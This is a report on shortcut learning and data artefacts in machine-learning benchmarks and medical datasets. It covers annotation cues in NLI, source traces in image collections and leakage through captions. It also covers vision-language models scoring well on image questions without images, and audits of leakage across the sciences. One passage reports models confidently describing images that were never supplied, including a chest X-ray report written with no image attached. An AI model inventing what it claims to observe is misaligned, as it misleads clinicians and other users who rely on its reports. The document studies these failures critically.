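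Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. Its only features were words and pairs of neighbouring words. One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses follow.

| Hypothesis | Label | Possible cue |
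|---|---|---|
| "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Entailment | Vague number, no mention of gender |
| "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Neutral | An added purpose |
| "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Contradiction | A negation |

The classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

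To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated how much more often each word occurred with a label than chance would predict:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The value is zero for a word that is equally common under every label. Negations scored high for contradiction, as did "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and "tall", "favorite" and "because" with neutral. Length was also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

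The workers' instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. The guidelines give an example based on two dogs running through a field. The true sentence mentions "animals outdoors", and the possibly true one has puppies running "to catch a stick". But even the words most indicative of a label are not very frequent, which suggests that the workers used many strategies.

The cues also inflated the scores of models that read both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues called a test question easy if the hypothesis-only classifier answered it correctly and hard if it didn't. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap supports this, but a model that had learned only what the classifier had learned would have scored 0% on the hard questions, so the best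 model must also have been comparing the sentences.

Deleting the easy questions would not repair the collection. If a developer removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain in neutral and entailed sentences and become a new cue that the label is not contradiction. The individual questions are also correct, since a dog is an animal. The problem is that the cues are unevenly distributed across the labels, so Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing them.

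The problem was common in datasets of the time. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a finding by Poliak and colleagues that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. On a task that involved choosing the right ending for a short story, models trained on the endings alone matched the best results of the day.

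Later collectors tried to make such cues less useful. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a collection whose writers tried to produce questions that existing models would get wrong. In its second round, a version of the language model RoBERTa given only the hypotheses scored 42.6%. The version also given the premises scored just 43.3%, so the questions were too hard for either version to show much understanding.

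### Telling where a photograph came from

Image collections carry traces of the people who assembled them. In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced Name That Dataset, a game in which a model has to identify which collection a picture comes from. Their classifier did far better than chance on 12 collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger collections, whose makers had aimed for variety. These included YFCC, with 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from across the internet; and DataComp, with a billion images from an archive of web pages.

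A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could study labelled examples for as long as they liked. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) reached 72.4%.

Memorisation doesn't explain these scores. When Liu and He divided one collection at random into three, a network could memorise which training image belonged to which part, but it scored only about 33% on new images, no better than chance. To test whether the network was relying on technical traces such as file compression, they also trained and tested it on images with altered colours, added noise, blurring or reduced resolution. Its accuracy stayed above 75% except at the lowest resolution, 32 by 32 pixels, where it was 68.4%. They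 concluded that the network was using more than such traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these tests missed an important trace, the size of the original image. Software resizes every picture to the same dimensions before training, and enlarging a small picture leaves different marks from shrinking a large one. Many DataComp images are about 100 pixels across, while CC has more at around 640. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify which collection an image came from, then tested them on computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures made at 100 pixels to DataComp, and 49% to 57% of those made at 640 pixels to CC.

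This is good evidence that the networks can use image size, but it does not show how much of their accuracy depends on it. Shrinking all images to 112 pixels before enlarging them to the usual 224 lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%, which is still twice the chance level. This also removes fine detail that belongs to the scene.

To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters using DINOv2, a network that describes images and was not trained on the collections' names. With the best possible matching of clusters to collections, 46.95% of the images fell in the cluster matched to their own collection. They take this as a sign that the content differs far less than Liu and He's result implies. However, clustering finds only the broadest groupings, so it can miss real differences. For example, one collection could contain twice as many kitchens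 as another without kitchens forming their own cluster.

Some of the remaining differences are easy to see. Among the correctly clustered images, those from CC mostly showed people, clothes and indoor scenes, those from DataComp looked like product photographs, and those from YFCC showed landscapes and streets. Liu and He's volunteers had also mentioned white backgrounds and products in DataComp and scenery in YFCC. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) looked for such differences in more detail, including differences in how well each collection covers real-world objects and concepts.

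A model that can recognise which collection a picture came from does harm only when the collections also differ in their labels, as the COVID-19 archives did. A developer who took pictures of shoes mainly from DataComp and pictures of dogs mainly from Flickr would make the same kind of shortcut possible, even if every picture were labelled correctly. The model could then rely on the size of the original file, which nobody would notice by looking at the resized pictures.

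### Marks left by processing

Software can also create a cue in laboratory data that contained none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory tests blood samples for the genetic material of a bacterium, and none of the samples contains any. The analysis software adds 0.5 to every count, because it cannot take the logarithm of zero, and then divides by the total number of genetic fragments read from the sample. If the laboratory happens to have read 10 million fragments from each cancer patient and 5 million from each healthy person, the healthy people get higher values.

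The software now reports 0.05 units of the bacterium per million fragments in every cancer patient and 0.10 in every healthy person. A model that uses this one value has an AUC of 1.0, although the original count was zero for everyone. A held-out test set would contain the same artefact. A developer could find it by checking the original counts, but not if they downloaded only the processed table.

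In one real case, processing gave away the answer to models that outline diseased tissue in medical images. Some of these models receive a short caption with each image, such as one describing a small pink polyp on the right of a picture of the bowel. On standard tests, the captions make the outlines much more accurate. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) traced where the words in these captions came from.

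For the bowel images, software had calculated the size word from the correct outline, which was later used to score the model. It wrote "small" if the polyp covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" from 8% to 30%, and "large" above that. This rule reproduced 2,617 of the 2,633 captions that the researchers checked in bowel and breast collections. The model therefore received part of the answer, which no doctor would have before the model drew the outline.

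Nataraj and colleagues then edited the captions one part at a time. They measured how well the model's outline matched the correct one using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, on a scale from 0 to 100. On bowel images and chest X-rays, captions cut down to the words describing the extent of the disease kept 84% to 98% of the benefit of full captions. Calling a polyp a rock in the caption did not make the model's outline less accurate.

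This is data leakage in the narrow sense, but the captions also changed what the model learned. Models trained on the full captions did worse when later given only the image than models whose training captions left out the extent. People rather than software wrote the captions for the chest X-rays, but they checked what they wrote against the correct outlines, and the effect was similar.

### Medical questions without the pictures

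Developers of vision-language models, which accept both images and text, report progress using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good score on questions about X-rays shows that a model can read X-rays by asking the same questions without the images.

When asked 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, every model described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a formal report of no acute abnormality when asked to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had attached. Asadi and colleagues call such an invented picture a mirage.

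They then gave six benchmarks, three medical and three general, to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models of late 2025. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. Averaged across models, the share kept ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

These percentages are ratios that aren't corrected for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would still keep about two-thirds of its accuracy. For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions each answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, and these figures are easier to interpret.

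| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams), GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
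| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Questions in the two medical benchmarks have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and all three models did much better than that without the images. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on either medical benchmark. On the microscopy questions, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

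For the last column of the table, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining microscopy questions, the models scored close to chance even with the images.

### A small model that beat the radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions, without the images. The model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developer had released it months before the benchmark appeared, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test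 questions.

The small model trained on examples in the benchmark's own style and learned which answers tend to go with which questions, not how to read X-rays. The radiologists would not normally have had that preparation, so the comparison is weak evidence of who would do better in a clinic. But it shows that a model could top this benchmark without being able to interpret images.

### Answering and guessing

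Benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and then remove the questions it answers correctly. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image without comment, using GPT-5.1 and the questions from the three benchmarks in the table.

The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was explicitly told to guess. In MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower with this instruction in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. A benchmark designer who looks for questions that a model can answer without the images will therefore miss some of them by telling the model to guess.

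Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but when it behaves as if it could see an image, it also draws on patterns in the benchmark without mentioning them. They think manual screening misses these patterns because people look for flaws they already know about, such as implausible wrong answers or a question that reveals its own answer. A person reading one question at a time is unlikely to notice patterns that a language model repeats across the thousands of questions it wrote, and cannot tell whether a question was in another model's training data.

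Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images also rose on two benchmarks when the instructions merely mentioned the benchmark's name, which supports the idea that models recognise a benchmark's patterns. But the comparison between answering and guessing involved only one model, and the guessing instruction also told it to write down its reasons, which could have affected its choices. Asadi and colleagues say that their explanation of the mechanism is an inference. The drop in accuracy does not identify the extra cues, so it cannot show that a person would have been unable to find them.

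### Removing one cue at a time

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for specific cues in medical questions. They collected 7,706 questions from six datasets, including image quizzes from two medical journals, and withheld different parts of each question from the models they tested. The averages for the six datasets come from 13 versions of openly available models.

| What the models received | Six datasets | Repaired subset |
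|---|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and answer options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and answer options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Answer options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

On the original questions, adding the image raised the models' scores by less than nine percentage points over text alone. Wang and colleagues found similar results with a set of models that included newer ones, such as versions of Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4, though they did not repeat Asadi and colleagues' experiment.

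Some of the text in a question helps for good medical reasons. A patient's age and symptoms, for example, can make one diagnosis much more likely than another, and a doctor would use them too. The answer options should reveal nothing by themselves, but a model that Wang and colleagues trained on the options and the source dataset of each question scored 57.78% on one dataset where random guessing gives 20%. Exam writers often make the correct answer longer and more precise than the wrong ones because they want it to be indisputable.

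To test whether such habits affect a model's choices, Wang and colleagues edited questions to remove one cue while keeping the image, the correct answer and its medical meaning. For instance, if the correct option was much longer than the others, an edit could make a wrong option equally detailed. GPT-5.4 proposed the edits, and the team then ran 17 model versions 20 times on both forms of each question.

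| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option longer or more specific than the rest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the correct option gives a location, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.50 points |

These edits are stronger evidence than a partial-input score, because they change something in the question and measure the effect on a model that can still see the rest of it. In the questions where length was the cue, models chose the edited wrong option 9.47 percentage points more often and the other wrong options 2.87 points less often, so the edit drew models to one particular answer instead of making the whole question harder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may also have made that answer more medically plausible, so option length may not explain the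 entire drop.

They made similar edits to 200 images to which someone had added an arrow, circle or other hint. Removing the hints lowered accuracy by 3.75 points for one version of Qwen3.5 and 3.55 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Other models often mentioned the hints but lost little accuracy without them, so a model can mention a hint without depending on it.

Finally, they selected and repaired 1,000 difficult questions that seemed to require the image. Without the images, the models scored 5.21% on these, far worse than guessing. The selection probably favoured questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, much as deleting contradictions that contain "no" would turn the word into evidence against contradiction. A model might do better on this subset by avoiding whichever answer the text makes most likely.

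The full questions were almost as hard. Given the image, question and options, the models scored 26.59%, slightly less than with the image and options alone. When Wang and colleagues examined 70 errors, they blamed 29 on faulty questions or data, more than on any other single cause. Their subset makes it much harder to succeed from text alone, but a low score on it can reflect these faults as well as poor image reading.

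### Training a blind model on the test set

A blind test shows which questions a model can already answer without the picture, but not how much a model could learn from regularities in the questions. The developers of a competing model may train on similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers measure how much can be learned this way before releasing a benchmark.

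The test questions are divided at random into five parts. A text-only language model trains on the questions and answers in four parts, then answers the questions in the fifth. This is repeated with a different part held out each time, so that every question is answered by a model that did not train on it. The gain over the same model's score before training estimates how much patterns in the benchmark itself help a model answer the questions.

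| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (visual tasks such as judging depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

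VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use fixed templates for their questions. This makes the answers very uneven, and a model can learn the patterns without looking at the images. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, 64 of the questions that ask which of two objects is closer include books, and the books are closer in 60 of them. Bookcases appear in 42 of these questions and are never the closer object.

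The blind model learned almost nothing from MMMU, although by another measure, the share of questions on which it ranked the correct option first, it gained 5.4 points. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU mostly reflects knowledge from a model's original training. A benchmark with few exploitable patterns of its own can therefore still have a high blind score, and balancing its answers would do little to lower that score.

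The patterns in VSI-Bench also affect the scores of models that receive the video. Brown and colleagues trained a vision-language model on 10,000 new questions made from the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The first figure alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model understood space better.

They then used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of questions that were easiest to answer from such patterns. The trained model had scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it, and this gap widened to 16.7 points after the removal. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points, so the improvement depended on which questions were removed.

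### Whether models ignore the pictures

None of these tests shows that models ignore images when they have them, as Asadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say explicitly. One example in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a question about the colour of a pavement. The options may make "grey" the obvious choice without the photograph, but the photograph also shows a grey pavement. A model that answers "grey" could therefore have used the options or the photograph.

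Asadi and colleagues' own results contain good evidence that models do use images. After they removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of the three models could answer without the images, the models still answered 67% to 73% of the rest correctly with the images. The text alone is very unlikely to explain these scores, since it had just led all three models to wrong answers on the same questions. The microscopy questions provide no such evidence, because scores on them were near chance after the same procedure.

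The same caution applies to text. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports an experiment that removed the premises from MultiNLI only during testing. RoBERTa, trained on complete sentence pairs, then scored 35.2% on one test set, about the same as always choosing the most common label. The hypotheses still contained the cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found, but RoBERTa did not fall back on them. This does not rule out that it used them alongside the premises, since inputs without a premise were unlike anything in its training.

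A low score on a partial-input test is also weaker evidence than it seems. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 9,000 questions about CT and MRI scans. The wrong options for each disease came from the same part of the body, and "no disease" was always an option. Without images, models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the same as guessing, and Butsanets and colleagues concluded that the benchmark is free from linguistic shortcuts.

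Their design clearly works better than older benchmarks, on which the same models could answer some questions from the text. But the results from Brown and colleagues suggest that the conclusion goes too far. Before training, their blind model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2%) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5%). Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. RadImageNet-VQA also builds its questions from templates, so no one can rule out patterns of this kind without first training a blind model on those questions.

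Even that would not find every cue, because partial-input tests give only a lower bound on the information available, as Nataraj and colleagues point out. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions begin with "Is", half of its scans have a white border, and all four combinations are equally common. The answer is "yes" when both features or neither are present, and "no" otherwise. A model given only the text or only the scan will score 50%, the same as guessing, but a model given both can score 100% from the first word and the border, without using the part of the scan that shows the patient.

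## How common proxy artefacts are, and how well that has been measured

Rich Caruana, the Microsoft researcher who worked on the pneumonia project, told the North Carolina Medical Journal that "every model ever trained with machine learning on any medical data set" had picked up about half a dozen wrong things. By "wrong" he meant patterns that are statistically true in the data but wrong for the model's intended purpose, which is nearly the definition of a proxy artefact.

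The claim can't be literally true, because a model that predicts death from a patient's sex alone can learn at most one wrong thing. It is more plausible for models trained on many features from routine care, but the interview supports it only with examples and gives no count. In one example, a model rates a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway as low-risk because such patients usually get very good treatment. In another, a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. Its records include no such patients who went without aspirin, so a model trained on them can't estimate the risk of leaving it out. The aspirin example is a gap in the data, and a model might not learn anything false from it.

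Caruana (2017) put the point more cautiously in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*: "Most data has unexpected landmines." The pneumonia records do contain close to half a dozen landmines. Asthma, chest pain, chronic lung disease and heart disease all lowered the predicted risk, and the model rated patients aged 105 as safer than patients aged 95. But this is one dataset that Caruana's group had studied for two decades. The count would also be lower for a health insurer, who could use the same model unedited.

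### In the data, in the model, in the clinic

People who call proxy artefacts common may mean that datasets contain them, that models use them, or that their use harms patients. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that a dataset contains a proxy artefact, a researcher has to establish that a feature is associated with the label in the data and that this association fails where the model will be used. The dataset alone can establish only the first point. Work on images, such as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), adds an earlier step, which is to check whether the images contain the cue at all. That paper discusses the finding that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, even though human experts can't see it there. Race is therefore available as a cue, but it can mislead a diagnostic model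 only if it is also associated with the diagnosis in the training data.

To show that a model uses the artefact, researchers have to test the model itself. They can edit the cue and see whether the output changes, measure accuracy within groups that share the cue, or inspect the cue's effect directly in a glass-box model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) points out that a high score does not settle whether a model uses the artefact.

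Evidence of harm has to come from decisions and their results, such as patients who died after a hospital sent them home. There is good evidence that public X-ray collections contain the chest-drain artefact and that networks use it, but the experiments followed no patients, so they could not show whether the artefact causes harm. Evidence of harm is scarce throughout the literature, and none of the attempts to count proxy artefacts measures harm.

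### Reviews of medical imaging

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and chose 37 for detailed analysis. They were looking for methods of detecting shortcuts and reducing their effects, so the proportion they chose (21%) is not an estimate of how many medical-imaging studies contain a shortcut.

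Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues also state that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report them. Their set of papers was chosen because the papers deal with shortcuts, so it can't show what most other papers do. If they are right, though, this matters a great deal for any count of shortcuts, because when a paper mentions none, usually nobody tested for them.

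Another review, *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), starts from datasets instead of papers. It proposes a "living" review that researchers would keep updating as they learn more about public medical imaging datasets. The proposal grew out of a year of webinars and a workshop with around 50 researchers. Its demonstration database links 16 datasets of chest X-rays and skin lesions to 24 "research artifacts".

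Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues use "artifact" differently from this report, in the archaeologist's sense of something a person has made. For them, a research artifact is any later evidence about a dataset, such as a report of a shortcut, a set of extra annotations, or a new dataset derived from the old one. The 24 research artifacts therefore don't amount to one and a half faults per dataset.

The demonstration also covers only sixteen datasets, from two specialties. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) surveys more than 1,000 open medical-imaging datasets, so sixteen is less than 2% of that number. The living review does not yet have a way to check the quality of contributions.

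Its main contribution is to explain why the known cases are hard to count. Researchers discover problems after a dataset is published, and the original documentation often stays unchanged. The makers of CheXpert released it without the recommended datasheet. Some of them later helped write one, but the dataset's page doesn't link to it, so a developer who downloads CheXpert can miss what others already know about it.

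### Leakage across the sciences

The largest count concerns data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 papers in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. These covered 17 fields and 329 affected studies. Their 2023 version had 22 papers and 294 affected studies. They have since kept updating the list, and by May 2024 Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

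The counts of affected studies for some early entries fell as the list grew. The 2022 version listed all 62 studies in a radiology review as affected, but the 2024 version lists 16. For an audit of 30 computer-security papers, the count fell from 30 to 22.

The total of 648 is hard to interpret without knowing how many studies the reviewers read. Twenty of the 41 entries give that number. Across those 20 entries, 560 of 1,014 studies were affected, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in reviews of family-relations research and satellite imaging. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560 affected studies, and excluding it lowers the overall share to 48%.

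Leakage is common where researchers have looked for it, but most of it is not the kind of fault that makes asthma look protective. Fourteen of the 41 entries list the lack of any split between training and test data, an elementary mistake that a developer can make even with sound records. The categories closest to proxy artefacts are "illegitimate features", meaning inputs the model should not have had, and "sampling bias", meaning test cases that don't represent the population of interest. Seven entries list illegitimate features and six list sampling bias. One lists both, so 12 of the 41 list at least one of them.

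Even those 12 may not all involve proxy artefacts. As an example of sampling bias, Kapoor and Narayanan cite an autism study that left out borderline cases. Leaving them out makes the test too easy, but it doesn't necessarily give the model a false cue. They found a clearer example in their own check of research on predicting civil war, where one study's model used proxies for the outcome and reached near-perfect accuracy.

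Kapoor and Narayanan call their list a lower bound on the number of errors, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, and they don't present it as a systematic sample. Medical fields make up most of the list. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, from their newsletter AI Snake Oil, suggests that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking work in their field. It also describes the total of about 650 as probably a "vast underestimate". That is surely right for the number of faulty studies in the world, but it doesn't mean that 55% is too low as a rate, since people are more likely to review a literature when they already suspect something is wrong with it.

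### Thirty security papers

Only one of these counts treats proxy artefacts as a separate category. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years, on subjects such as malware and network attacks. They looked for ten pitfalls, including spurious correlations that let a model separate the classes without solving the security problem.

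Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. Their agreement before discussion was good (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.83). They found spurious correlations present in six of the 30 papers (20%). If the papers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 37%, but Arp and colleagues picked them as representative examples of successful work.

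The reviewers also had a category for papers that gave too little information to judge. For spurious correlations, they used it when a paper's researchers had not tried to explain what their model was doing, so these papers could contain further cases. The six cases they counted are fairly solid, because the reviewers gave researchers the benefit of the doubt and did not count problems that a paper had corrected.

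Every paper in this audit had at least three of the ten pitfalls. The nine pitfalls other than spurious correlations include poor baselines and unsuitable measures of accuracy, so that finding doesn't show how common proxy artefacts are. Estimates for the same 30 papers vary widely with the definition used. Arp and colleagues' figure for spurious correlations is 20%, while the leakage list has given 100% and later 73%. The 73% matches the share in which Arp and colleagues found at least some "data snooping", their term for training with information that would not be available in practice.

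Arp and colleagues also tested the effect of such a cue, using Android apps. Researchers often label an app as malicious if enough virus scanners flag it. In a large public archive, most apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten scanners come from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store.

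One detector caught 96.4% of the malware when the apps came from a mix of stores, but 84.6% when they all came from Google's store. A second detector's rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that counted most towards calling an app harmless, which is direct evidence that a model had learned to recognise the store. The size of the fall is weaker evidence, because malware that has got into Google's store may be harder to detect, in which case a detector with no shortcut would also have done worse.

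### Falls in accuracy at new hospitals

The same difficulty affects a much larger body of evidence, in which researchers test a medical model on outside data and compare the result with its original score. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 such studies of 86 algorithms, published from 2015 to April 2021. Performance fell on outside data for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

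If outside data were no harder, chance alone would lower about half of the scores, so the 81% figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. The large falls are better evidence. Yu and colleagues could not find the cause, since no study characteristic was associated with the size of the gap.

In a newer and much smaller review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) searched for CT and MRI studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and included six. The median fall in AUC across the six was about 0.03. Of the 290 records they discarded on a first reading, 211 had no external validation.

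Suleman and colleagues write that performance was consistently lower on outside data, most notably in specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom a model correctly clears. But their table shows mixed results for specificity. Of the six studies, four report it on both internal and outside data. It rose in two, from 87.2% to 91.2% and from 91% to 92.8%, and fell slightly in a third, from 68% to 67%. In the fourth, a model that detects neck fractures fell from 94% to 70% when tested on older trauma patients. That study used only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, and the researchers suggested that older adults' anatomy or the quality of their scans might explain the fall.

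A model can lose accuracy in this way without using any shortcut. For example, a hypothetical model that uses only signs of the disease detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Hospital A, a referral centre, sees mostly severe disease, and hospital B sees mostly mild disease.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases among the diseased | 80% | 20% |
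| Diseased patients detected | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.5 + (0.82 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.86 | 0.5 + (0.58 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.74 |

The AUC falls by 0.12, enough to put this model in the worst quarter of those in Yu and colleagues' review, although the model has learned nothing false. Differences in image quality or in how doctors confirm a diagnosis can have the same effect. Developers can also cause it by choosing the version of a model that scored best on their own data, since part of that score is luck.

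Easy test cases can also hide a model's dependence on a proxy artefact. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes a public set of breast ultrasound scans that contained very straightforward examples. A model might keep its score on such a set even without a cue it relied on at its home hospital. Some artefacts, such as the effective treatment of asthmatics and the chest drain, cause no fall in score because they also hold at the new hospital. The size of the fall is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a model depends on proxy artefacts, but it is still useful as a measure of how far a published score can be trusted elsewhere.

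### Planting the cue on purpose

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by creating the artefacts deliberately. It used MRI scans from more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer at one university hospital. The task was to determine whether a single scan slice contained a tumour. The records also included more than 100 features of the patient, the scanner and the procedure.

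For each feature they could test, Won and colleagues built a training set in which it predicted the label perfectly. For example, all the slices with tumours might come from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all the slices without tumours from 3-tesla scanners. The validation set, used to choose the best version of each network, had the same arrangement. They then tested two networks of different designs on patients chosen at random and got the following results.

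| Planted cue | Accuracy with the cue (validation) | Accuracy without it (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% and 99% | 52% and 55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% and 100% | 52% and 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Menopause | 85% and 71% | 71% and 69% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70% and 75% | 74% and 77% |
| None (smallest training set) | 71% and 75% | 77% and 79% |

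Won and colleagues call magnet strength and image orientation the two dominant signals, but this doesn't mean that two features out of 100 are proxy artefacts in the original data. Every patient in the collection had cancer, and the slices with and without tumours come from the same kind of scan, so magnet strength would not ordinarily show which slices had tumours. The orientation signal came from flipping images during data preparation. Many other features were too unbalanced, or missing for too many patients, to test, and the paper reports results for five features.

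The experiment is much better evidence about whether models learn the artefacts in their data. All five cues predicted the label perfectly in training, but the networks came to rely entirely on only two of them. Networks trained with the surgery cue did almost as well on ordinary patients as those trained without any planted cue. People can't tell a 1.5-tesla scan from a 3-tesla one by eye, but the networks used that difference far more readily than menopause. Counting the suspicious associations in a dataset would therefore overstate the number of shortcuts models learn from it, at least for networks that read images.

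### The counts side by side

| Study | What it counted | Out of how many | Result | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues | Papers for detailed analysis of methods against shortcuts | 173 papers | 37 | Which methods exist | How many datasets or models have shortcuts |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | Later evidence about datasets, of any kind | 16 datasets | 24 items | That knowledge about a dataset grows after its release | The share of datasets with a proxy artefact |
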